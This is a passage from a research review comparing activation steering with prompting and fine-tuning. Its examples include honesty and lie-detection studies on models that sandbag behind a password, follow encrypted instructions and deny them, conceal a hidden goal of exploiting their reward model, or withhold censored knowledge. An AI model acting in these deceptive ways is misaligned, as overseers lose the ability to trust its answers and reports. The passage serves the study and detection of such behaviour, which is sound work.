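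The supervised steering vector in the bottom row of the table is also trained to make the example answers more probable, but it doesn't learn detection, and it scored almost zero. So training a vector on examples does not by itself guarantee good steering. Wu and colleagues suggested that learning detection and steering together may be the approach to pursue. But their comparison doesn't show that joint learning made the difference, because they also fixed the length of the ReFT-r1 vector and left the other vector's length free. Researchers have since trained vectors that score higher on AxBench.

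### Detecting concepts

The second half of AxBench tests how well a method can tell whether a passage contains a concept. Some of the passages without the concept are deliberately hard, because they use a word related to it in another sense. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random passage with the concept than to a random passage without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

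| Method | Detection (average AUROC) | Steering (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature picked with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The three best detectors all used the model's activations. The simplest scored highest, though Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the three. Prompting in this test meant asking GPT-4o-mini to rate how strongly the concept was present, so a vector inside a 2-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a separate and probably more capable model rating the text.

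The margin is small, though, and a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so the test passages must contain fairly obvious verbal clues. How well a method detected a concept also had little to do with how well it steered. A linear probe, which is a classifier trained to recognise the concept from activations, was almost the best detector but one of the worst steering methods. A direction can carry reliable information about a concept even if pushing activations along it doesn't produce that concept. This counts against the assumption that finding where a model represents something is most of the work of controlling it.

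### Why prompting might win

Wu and colleagues measured the gap but did not test what causes it. There are two plausible causes, and the first is training. Developers train chat models on large numbers of instructions, and "mention this topic in your answer" is an easy instruction to state and to follow. If training is the cause, prompting should improve as models get better at following instructions. Prompting did score much higher on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one, though the comparison is rough because the two models had different concepts. Training would also help explain why prompting looked so poor in some early tests. Turner and colleagues found that a prompt made toxicity worse in OPT, a model that had no such training.

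The other lies in how a prompt enters the computation. A steering vector adds the same $\alpha v$ to every token's activation. A prompt works through the attention heads, and how much they bring in from it depends on the current token, so the change has the form

$$h_t' = h_t + \Delta_t$$

where $\Delta_t$ depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. It can be large where a mention of the concept would fit and close to zero in the middle of a technical term. It can also differ at every layer. A fixed vector has to be strong enough to bring out the concept somewhere, and it then applies that strength everywhere.

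The natural selection example fits this account. Under the written prompt, the model compared nature to an artist working on a sculpture, then correctly explained how birds with better beaks leave more offspring. The judge rated the answer 1 for the concept and 2 each for relevance and fluency, giving a score of 1.5. With the SAE direction, the answer began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the turnout, as if describing an event. The cheerfulness had affected the subject matter as well as the tone, and the score fell to 1.2. A single example can't establish the cause, but the vector could not act on tone and subject matter separately.

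### What AxBench leaves out

AxBench tests whether Gemma models can be made to mention concepts such as rental services or C++ syntax, and nothing in their training would make them resist such a request. It therefore covers the cases where prompting is most likely to work. It does not test behaviours that a model avoids even when asked, such as revealing something its developers trained it to hide. It also does not test suppressing a concept or conversations of more than one turn.

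The comparison also provides little evidence of how much each method reduces a model's capabilities. The judge's instruction rating covers only whether the answer is on topic, so an on-topic answer full of errors can still get full marks. Both models come from one family and are small by current standards. Defenders of steering raised further objections to the design, but these gaps alone make it risky to apply the ranking to safety work, where the behaviours of most interest are often ones a model resists.

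### Anthropic's comparison of honesty methods

Honesty is one such behaviour. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, published by the AI company Anthropic, tested prompting, fine-tuning and steering on models that say things they appear to know are false. They used five settings:

| Setting | Model | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7, as released | Gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want the answer for something harmful |
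| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7, as released | Says false things when a system prompt gives it a role with a reason to lie |
| Password Lock | Claude Sonnet 3.7, fine-tuned | Does badly on mathematics problems unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Claude Sonnet 3.7, fine-tuned | Obeys encrypted instructions and denies knowing of them |
| Hidden goal | Claude Haiku 3.5, fine-tuned | Exploits known biases in the system that scores its answers and denies it |

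For each setting, Wang and colleagues gathered evidence that the model could have answered correctly. In Harm Pressure, for example, it answered the same questions correctly without the harmful context.

They allowed no task-specific supervision. A method could learn from general examples of honesty but not from labelled truths and lies in the five settings, because honesty matters most where nobody can check the answer and such labels wouldn't exist. Every method therefore had to generalize to a kind of lie that its data didn't include.

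Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception was the most effective single step and raised the average to 52%. Adding a prompt to the fine-tuned model raised the average to 65%. The prompt told the model that everything it wrote inside a special pair of tags would be completely honest, and then opened those tags.

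Honesty steering also helped, but less than prompting or fine-tuning did. Combining steering with fine-tuning did not beat prompting either. In the lie detection test, the model had to judge whether a given reply contained falsehoods. Asking the model gave an average AUROC of 0.82, while a steered model reached 0.54, barely better than guessing. The best method, an honesty-trained model with the special prompt, reached 0.88.

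This is evidence against a fairly basic form of steering. The vector came from one pair of texts, in which an assistant with a harmful system prompt either confesses to it or denies it. Wang and colleagues tried some simpler pairs, ran a small search over strengths, and applied the vector at a middle layer. Panickssery and colleagues had avoided single pairs because they considered them inconsistent. The prompts were more varied and included one with 128 worked examples, which was the best prompt when used without fine-tuning.

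Wang and colleagues qualified their negative results, writing that steering might have done better with dedicated development and that honesty may be unusually difficult to steer. They added that steering had already been useful in safety audits of leading models. Prompting did poorly in the hidden-goal setting, where it got honest answers only 10% of the time, compared with 36% for fine-tuning.

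A later result suggests that steering can make at least some models considerably more honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on questions about known facts or facts given in the prompt, the two kinds that Wang and colleagues had used. But these figures compare steering only with the unsteered model, so a good prompt might have done as well.

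### Models trained to censor

Three of Anthropic's five settings used models that researchers had trained to lie, and these may differ from models that became dishonest during ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses a more natural case, open models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or make false claims in response. They also sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge they withhold.

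The main tests put 90 questions on 12 topics to two models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Another language model used a list of more than 1,500 checked facts to give each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

Casademunt and colleagues made their steering vector from 306 pairs of texts. In both texts of a pair, the assistant makes the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but in one the user has told it to be accurate and in the other to give false information. The vector is the mean difference in activations between the two versions. They also tried a vector made from the single confession pair in Anthropic's study, which improved honesty scores about as much but did not reduce false claims. They used the same 10 separate questions to choose the layer and strength for steering and the wording of a system prompt.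 The prompt chosen for the larger model began "Be completely honest. Never lie, mislead, or withhold factual information."

| Method | Honesty score, Qwen3-32B | Honesty score, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| System prompt | 52.3 | 19.8 |
| Fine-tuning on general honesty data | 52.0 | 40.2 |
| Steering | 59.5 | 25.9 |
| Plain text completion, no chat format | 62.9 | 34.8 |
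| Few-shot prompting, 16 examples | 66.1 | 25.8 |

Steering beat the written instruction on both models, the reverse of the AxBench result. On the larger model, it ranked third of the eight techniques tested, ahead of fine-tuning, although the paper's summary lists only few-shot prompting, plain text completion and fine-tuning as the most reliable. Steering also cut the share of answers with a false claim from 36.6% to 24.8%, while the system prompt hardly changed that share.

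Neither steering nor the system prompt improved truthfulness much on the smaller model. Steering made refusals less common but barely changed the share of answers with false claims. The system prompt reduced that share from 45.4% to 36.2% but doubled the share of refusals.

An instruction to be honest is weak here probably because the developers trained these models against giving honest answers on exactly these topics. AxBench does not test this kind of behaviour, and one study of two related models is weak evidence that steering generally wins on it. Steering also beat only the instruction. Few-shot prompting did clearly better than steering on the larger model and equally well on the smaller one. It also seems to work differently from an instruction. Honesty rose noticeably even when the earlier exchanges in the context were random chats unrelated to truthfulness, which led Casademunt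 and colleagues to suggest that a full context weakens the effect of the censorship training.

They could try only text-based methods on much larger models, because they lacked the hardware to load those models and access their activations. Sixteen worked examples raised the honesty score of DeepSeek-R1 from 15.3 to 76.9 and that of Qwen3.5-397B from 27.1 to 50.5. Plain text completion scored higher, at 82.6 and 75.6 respectively.

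## The reply that the tests undersold steering

Some proponents accepted the scores in these comparisons but argued that steering had lost because the testers picked directions that do not control the output, made vectors from poor data, or added them at the wrong layer or strength. Some also complained that prompting has an advantage because chat models have been trained extensively to follow instructions.

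This reply has some merit, since AxBench selected its SAE features using automatic labels and Anthropic made its honesty vector from a single pair of texts. But the studies behind it mostly showed only that better choices improve steering. To complete the argument, they also needed to compare steering with a good prompt on the same task.

### Choosing SAE features by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that the steering tests in AxBench often used the wrong kind of feature. A feature can respond reliably to some kind of text without making the model write that kind of text. They distinguished "input features", which track the input, from "output features", which have an understandable effect on the model's writing.

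To tell them apart, they used the logit lens, which treats a feature's direction as if it were the model's final activation and converts it into token scores. They kept the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also among those 20.

For the output score, they ran the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly. They found the listed token that now ranked highest in the model's predictions and computed

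$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ is the token's probability. The output score is the rise in $P$ compared with the unsteered model. It takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor and needs no examples of the concept.

One feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost 0. Turning it up made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Turning up a feature for "hair", which has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. Features in the first half of the model's layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have the reverse. Few features scored high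 on both.

Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores and found that the rest steered much better. In their own test this is partly circular, since they measured success by counting the same listed tokens that define the output score. AxBench is a more independent check. They reran its SAE test on Gemma-2-9B and compared the results with AxBench's published scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
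|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered score is about three times the score AxBench reported, but filtering accounts for only part of the increase. At layer 31, three-quarters of the gain appeared in the rerun, before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggested that this initial gain came from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the judge. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

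The scores also depend on how the ratings are averaged. AxBench combines the three ratings for each answer and then averages over answers, whereas Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers and then combined the averages. Suppose one answer gets 0 for the concept and 2 on the other two ratings, and another gets 0 for relevance and 2 on the other two. Under AxBench's rule, both answers score 0, so the average is 0. Under Arad and colleagues' rule, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which combine to 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. For the same ratings, their rule never gives a lower score than AxBench's and often gives a higher one.

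The filter also changes which concepts are in the test. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept. The 0.546 is an average over only the concepts whose features passed the check, while the scores for LoRA and prompting are averages over all the concepts. A developer can use the output score to avoid features that won't steer, but it doesn't supply a better feature for the concept the developer wanted. Even with these advantages, the filtered SAEs scored about half as high as prompting.

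Later work supports the point that the choice of feature matters. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that did not respond at any strength tried ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36. This is somewhat at odds with Arad and colleagues' finding that output features are mostly in the later layers, so there is no settled rule yet about which layers to search for features that steer.

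### Choosing features with labelled data

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered what they called a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They also steered Gemma-2-9B with SAE features, but they replaced the automatic labels with topics that people had chosen. Their data came from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball".

For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active. If the share passed a threshold, they counted this as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They then scored how well the predictions matched the real tags:

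$$F = \frac{2t}{2t + 999f + (1 - t)}$$

Here $t$ is the share of posts with the tag that the feature picks out, and $f$ is the share of posts without the tag that it picks out. The 999 comes from scoring each tag as if only one post in a thousand had it, so even a low rate of false alarms greatly reduces the score. A feature that picks out 80% of the baseball posts and 1% of the others scores 0.14, while one that picks out only 40% of the baseball posts but 0.01% of the others scores 0.53.

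Jørgensen and Hansen ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best remaining feature-tag pairs. They steered with each pair at 20 strengths on 20 instructions, repeatedly choosing the best strength on three-quarters of the instructions and scoring it on the rest. Wu and colleagues had also tuned the strength for each concept in AxBench, so Jørgensen and Hansen's change was to tune on more instructions. They described the change differently, saying that AxBench used one strength for every feature.

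On several forums, the steered answers scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. But Jørgensen and Hansen themselves said steering was still not fully competitive with prompting.

I doubt that the comparison with LoRA means much.

The tags, such as "China", "alcohol" and "dinosaur", are simpler than AxBench's concepts, which have labels such as "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, probably because, as Jørgensen and Hansen suggested, the model understands simple labels better. They took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running it on the tags. If simpler labels helped prompting, they would probably have helped LoRA too. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the tags that SAE features matched best, so the result applies to topics that the SAE represents well. A developer who starts with a particular topic may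 not find it among them.

The study does give good evidence about why SAEs did badly in AxBench. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen ran the new procedure on 100 random features with their original labels. These scored about as low as in AxBench, so tuning the strength more carefully was not enough to make them steer well. The features the new method selected steered better than random ones, even under their original labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that the score matters less than Arad and colleagues thought, at least once features have been matched to good labels.

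Steering nearly matched prompting when rated on the concept alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and relevance. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. With a "China" feature, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. They described feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production, and thought it more promising as a research tool for checking what a feature represents.

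They also questioned AxBench's judge, which sometimes gave 0 for a concept that was visibly present. When steered with a "cavalry" feature, the model mentioned a horse in a sentence about a chicken but scored 0 for the concept. But in three of the four failures they published, the answer also got 0 for fluency or relevance, so its overall score would have been 0 anyway. In a small trial, Danish students gave higher scores than the AI judge on some ratings, but there was no clear evidence that the judge was biased towards one method.

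All of these gains came from Gemma models. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same approach on Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of SAEs, and could not steer it well.

### Whether prompting is a fair baseline

Jørgensen and Hansen wrote that the prompting baseline "can seem unfair", because developers trained the model precisely to follow instructions. That training may well explain much of the gap between prompting and steering. But it is a poor reason for a developer to discount the result, since anyone who uses a chat model already benefits from that training. Jørgensen and Hansen conceded that the result is undeniably important for most practical applications.

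The objection is stronger when the aim is to find out how a model represents a concept. A prompt can work perfectly without revealing which direction carries the concept, so a steering method that loses to prompting may still have found the right direction. Comparing different ways of finding a direction with each other is more informative for that purpose.

Instruction training also can't fully explain AxBench's results. LoRA and LoReFT learned each concept from examples instead of a written instruction, and both beat the plain SAE and difference-in-means vectors by a wide margin.

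If instruction training gives prompting much of its lead, the lead should shrink in models without it and on behaviours the training discouraged. The results for OPT and the censored Qwen models fit this prediction, at least for written instructions. But neither Arad and colleagues nor Jørgensen and Hansen tested this prediction on AxBench, where both teams used the instruction-tuned Gemma.

### Better data for honesty steering

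In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues gave a similar reply about honesty. They attributed much of steering's poor results in AxBench and Anthropic's study to the data used to make the vectors and the choice of layer.

Their own vector came from 50 scenarios. In each, a system prompt assigned Llama-3.3-70B a role and told it that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user then asked about the mistake. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model wrote its own answers under both versions, so the activations came from text it would actually produce.

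Herbster and colleagues averaged the activations over each answer and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate honest answers from dishonest ones:

$$P(\text{honest}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. The steering direction $u$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. On Llama, it was close to the CAA direction from the same data, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. The main thing that the classifier adds is a boundary $m$, the point along $u$ at which it considers honesty and dishonesty equally likely. A token's position along the direction is $\rho = h \cdot u$, and Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of changing it:

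- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) is ordinary steering and moves every token by the same amount. At strength 1, that amount is the average distance between honest and dishonest answers.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves every token below $m$ to the same target, $\mu + \alpha\sigma_+$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma_+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest answers. It leaves the other tokens alone.
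- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) also changes only tokens below $m$, but moves each one by $2\alpha(m - \rho)$. At strength 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it.

StTP and StMP are therefore forms of conditional steering in which whether to steer is determined separately for each token. In an invented example, honest answers average 2 along the direction, dishonest answers average −2, and the boundary is at 0. The strength is 1 for SwFC and StMP. For StTP it is 0, which puts the target at 2.

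| Token's position before steering | After SwFC | After StTP | After StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (clearly dishonest) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.1 (just below the boundary) | 3.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 (honest side) | 5 | 1 | 1 |

All three methods correct the dishonest token equally, but StMP barely changes the borderline one. The actual settings were much stronger, with the StTP target for honesty set 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer.

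In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), Herbster and colleagues first tested the methods on 112 new scenarios with a dishonest system prompt, where an AI judge scored honesty from 0 to 100. They then used MASK, a benchmark of over 1,500 examples in six categories that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. To measure how much steering reduced capability, they used MMLU and AlpacaEval. For AlpacaEval, a judge compared steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests, so a win rate below 50% means steering made the answers worse.

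| Method on Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty under a dishonest prompt | Honest answers on MASK | MMLU accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% | 50% by definition |
| SwFC | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% | about 9% |
| StTP | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% | about 9% |
| StMP | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% | about 42% |

No method both made this model the most honest and kept most of its ability. StTP had the best MASK score, but its answers to ordinary requests lost to the unsteered model's about nine times in ten. With StMP, the model kept most of its ability but was less honest than with StTP, especially in the first test.

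Herbster and colleagues attributed the damage to the boundary. On Llama, activations from ordinary requests fall close to the boundary or below it, so StTP treats harmless text as dishonest and shifts its activations a long way. This did not happen on Qwen3.6-27B, where StTP raised honest answers on MASK from 63.2% to 78.4% and lowered the MMLU score by less than one point.

Toxicity was a fairer test, because the methods were not developed on it. A hostile system prompt cut Llama's score for non-toxic answers from 89.2 to 19.6. StTP and StMP brought it back to 83.1 and 79.0, with AlpacaEval win rates close to 50%. SwFC reached 85.0, but its win rate at that steering strength was about 6%. Selective steering can therefore avoid most of the capability loss, although a developer would have to check this for each model and behaviour.

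The results also give some support to the claim about data and layers. Plain SwFC did about as well on MASK as the two selective methods, so the gain in honesty did not depend on them. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, since honesty peaked sharply around layer 26 of 80 on Llama and layer 32 of 64 on Qwen. But Herbster and colleagues did not run an older vector with the new settings on MASK, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the data.

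Steering only the tokens that Llama generated had a much weaker effect. Honesty in the first test reached only 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 from steering the prompt as well. Much of the benefit probably comes from weakening the dishonest system prompt before the model starts to answer.

#### Lies that no prompt asked for

Three further tests applied the same Llama vector to dishonesty that did not come from an instruction to lie. In Among Us, a game in which two impostors try to deceive their crewmates, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. Herbster and colleagues attributed this to honesty rather than worse play because, they said, these methods cause no measurable loss of capability. But StTP did measurably reduce Llama's capability on their own benchmarks, so the 80% from StMP is the more trustworthy figure.

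AuditBench gives the clearest support for the reply. In this benchmark, an AI investigator tries to identify the hidden behaviours of models that have been trained not to confess to them. Without steering, the investigator succeeded 42% to 44% of the time. The benchmark's original honesty-steering tool lowered this to between 35% and 39%, while the new vector with StTP or StMP raised it to between 83% and 91%. The target models were the same, so the negative result for steering here depended on how the original testers had steered. Herbster and colleagues credited both the new data and the selective methods.

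They also tried the vector on a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways. They had fine-tuned this Llama model on risky financial advice, which cut its share of honest answers on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the vector from the original model raised that share to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6% with StMP. Steering did less for the broader misalignment, reducing misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with StTP and 20.8% with StMP.

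#### The missing prompt

None of these tests compares steering with a prompt meant to have the same effect. The closest comparison is a reference score from the first test, where Llama scored 93 for honesty under the honest version of the system prompt, well above any steered score. But that prompt replaced the dishonest one, whereas steering was applied with the dishonest prompt still in place, so the two scores do not measure the same thing.

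*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) had already tested a suitable baseline, which was to put an instruction to be honest and truthful before each original system prompt. It also tested a form of representation engineering that trains small additions to the model to make its activations more honest. Both methods made models more honest, but neither fully prevented lying. Running the honesty instruction on Llama-3.3-70B would have shown whether steering added anything beyond prompting.

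Herbster and colleagues instead compared their result with Anthropic's. Their steering cut dishonest answers on MASK by 60%, compared with 15% for Anthropic's. But Anthropic had steered a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and used only two of MASK's six kinds of question. The larger cut could come from a better vector, the model or the questions, and the comparison doesn't show whether the new vector would have beaten Anthropic's prompts.

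### Counting the published comparisons

Proponents could also point to the wider literature, in which steering wins more often than it loses. In their 2025 review, Wehner and colleagues recorded which method did better in each reviewed paper that compared representation engineering with another method. Where a paper tried several prompts, they used the best one.

| Compared with | Steering controls behaviour better | Equal | Worse |
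|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 3 | 5 |

The text of the review reports that steering beat prompting in 75% of 24 papers, but the table adds up to 25 papers, which would make the figure 72%. Seven comparisons with prompting also covered general capabilities, and steering preserved these better in four, equally well in one and worse in two.

A count like this weights every paper equally, so AxBench, with its hundreds of concepts, counts as much as a paper that tested one behaviour, and a win over a careless prompt counts as much as a win over a good one. Wehner and colleagues warned that most of the comparisons come from papers about representation engineering, which biases the results in its favour. Researchers who propose a steering method have more reason to tune it carefully than to spend time on the prompt. The complaint that a test undersold prompting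 applies to far more papers than the opposite complaint made about AxBench.

Representation engineering also includes more than adding a vector. Wehner and colleagues counted methods like LoReFT as part of it, whereas AxBench counts them as fine-tuning, so the same result could support steering in one study and count against it in the other.

The review found more agreement about combining methods. In all four papers that tested a combination, steering together with prompting, fine-tuning or an adjustment to the output probabilities gave more control than either method alone. According to the review, researchers typically tried this when steering had failed to beat the other method. In Li and colleagues' paper, one of the four, the gain over few-shot prompting was small. In the CAA paper, adding the vector to a prompt did not help with every behaviour.

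## The reply that better-trained vectors close the gap

Other researchers accepted AxBench as a test and tried to score better on it. They argued that prompting had won because the vectors were poorly made, and that vectors trained for steering would catch up. Anyone can check this by rerunning the benchmark, and by May 2026 two teams claimed to have beaten prompting on both of its Gemma models. But neither team's method adds one fixed vector at one layer. Single vectors also improved a great deal, but they still lost to prompting on most of the models tested.

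### Training a vector on preferences

Some of the critics of steering also defended it. Zhengxuan Wu was first author of AxBench and joint first author of one of the main replies, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, May 2025).

Wu and colleagues thought the training objective was probably the cause of the gap. Developers train chat models partly on preferences, using pairs that contain a better and a worse answer. The trained vectors in AxBench were trained only to make a set of example answers more probable. Reference-free Preference Steering, or RePS, trains the vector on pairs instead. For each concept it uses 72 instructions, each with an answer that incorporates the concept ($y^c$) and an ordinary answer ($y$).

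A training step on an instruction $x$ has two halves. In the first, RePS adds the vector $w$ at a positive strength picked at random and compares how probable the steered model finds the two answers:

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p_{\text{add}}(y^c \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\text{add}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, so an answer isn't penalized just for being long. The weight $\beta^+$ is at least 1, and it grows with how much more likely the unsteered model is to write the ordinary answer than the concept answer. Concept answers that the model would rarely write therefore count for more.

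In the second half, RePS takes away whatever part of each activation points along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0,\; h\cdot w)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

The ordinary answer should now win, so $\Delta^-$ is the same comparison with the two answers swapped. Training adjusts $w$ to reduce

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. The objective is bidirectional because the same $w$ has to bring the concept out when added and get rid of it when removed.

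An earlier preference method, BiPO, measured each answer's probability relative to the unsteered model, which encourages the steered model to stay close to the unsteered one. Wu and colleagues considered this the wrong incentive, because steering is supposed to produce answers the unsteered model would almost never give, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. RePS drops the comparison, which is why its name includes "reference-free". Vectors trained with BiPO scored only about 0.2 on AxBench.

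The same objective can train a LoRA or a LoReFT edit in place of a vector. The next table gives the steering scores for all three, and for a vector trained on the ordinary objective.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B, layer 22 | 27B, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, ordinary objective | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
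| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

The layers in the headings apply only to the vectors, since LoRA and LoReFT edit four layers each. The two smaller models are Gemma-2 and the two larger ones are Gemma-3. For the larger models, the team used 100 concepts and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128, so scores are comparable only within a column.

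The RePS vector beat prompting in one of six columns. On the Gemma-2 models, it roughly halved ReFT-r1's average gap to prompting, from 0.35 to 0.17. The vector reached 83% of the prompting score on the 9B model at its better layer, 83% on the 12B model and 82% on the 27B model, so there is no sign that the rest of the gap closes in bigger models. LoRA and LoReFT beat prompting on the smallest model but fell far behind on the larger ones, although Wu and colleagues noted that a longer search over settings might have helped both methods.

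The table also gives only weak support to the theory behind RePS. The supervised steering vector in AxBench, trained with the ordinary objective, averaged 0.026 on the Gemma-2 models. The new vectors averaged 0.650 with the same objective and 0.720 with the preference objective, so nearly all of the improvement came from other changes. The most likely cause is that the team varied the steering strength at random during training, where AxBench had kept it fixed at 1. They also searched over 72 combinations of settings for each method. The defenders were right that the original vector had been badly trained, but the lack of preference training was only a small part of the problem.

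### Generating the vector with a second network

RePS has to train a new vector for every concept, whereas a prompt works for a new concept as soon as someone writes it. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, tried to remove this disadvantage with a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets part of another network. (Wu was a co-author of this paper too.)

Sun and colleagues' hypernetwork starts as a copy of the Gemma model without its later layers. It takes a description of the concept, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and the steered model's activations on the user's instruction. From these it produces a vector, which the steered model adds to every token's activation at layer 20. They trained the hypernetwork on about 16,000 concepts from AxBench.

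On 500 concepts from the training set, with new instructions, HyperSteer scored 0.742 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. On 500 concepts that were not in the training set, it scored 0.608 and 0.934, against 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. The abstract describes HyperSteer as "on par" with prompting, which is true only of the concepts it was trained on. The new concepts are the fairer comparison, since the prompted model wasn't trained on any of the concepts.

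Another version of the hypernetwork received only the concept as input, so it produced the same vector for every instruction. On familiar concepts it scored 0.512 on the smaller model, almost the same as ReFT-r1. Giving the network the text of the instruction raised the score to 0.547, and giving it the model's activations raised it to 0.742. Most of HyperSteer's advantage therefore came from adapting the vector to each instruction, which isn't possible with a single stored vector.

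Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, gave up the vector altogether. Their method, FLAS, moves each activation in three small steps:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{3}\, f(h_k, t_k, c)$$

Here $c$ is the written description of the concept, $t_k$ marks how far along the path the step is, and $T$ acts as the steering strength. In FLAS, $f$ is a trained block much like a layer of the model, and its output depends on the token, the tokens before it and the steps already taken. If $f$ always returned the same vector, the method would be ordinary steering.

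With $T$ set to 2 for every concept, FLAS scored 1.015 on new concepts with the 2B model and 1.113 with the 9B model. Jin and colleagues called it the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. Its lead over prompting was large on the 2B model, at 0.253, but only 0.022 on the 9B model. The 9B lead could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the 2B model's score runs from 0.968 to 1.060.

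FLAS is still activation steering by the usual definition, because the original model's weights stay fixed and the edit happens at one layer. But the added block has 97.6 million trained parameters on the 2B model, compared with about two thousand numbers in a single vector, and it needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to overtake prompting. It also works by attending to a written description of the concept, much as the model's own layers attend to a prompt. FLAS looks more like a second, specially trained way of processing an instruction than like a better steering vector.

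### Imitating what a prompt does

A more direct approach is to measure what a prompt does to the activations and copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, first had a model answer questions under a steering prompt, such as an instruction to be sycophantic. They then ran the same answers through the model again without that prompt and subtracted:

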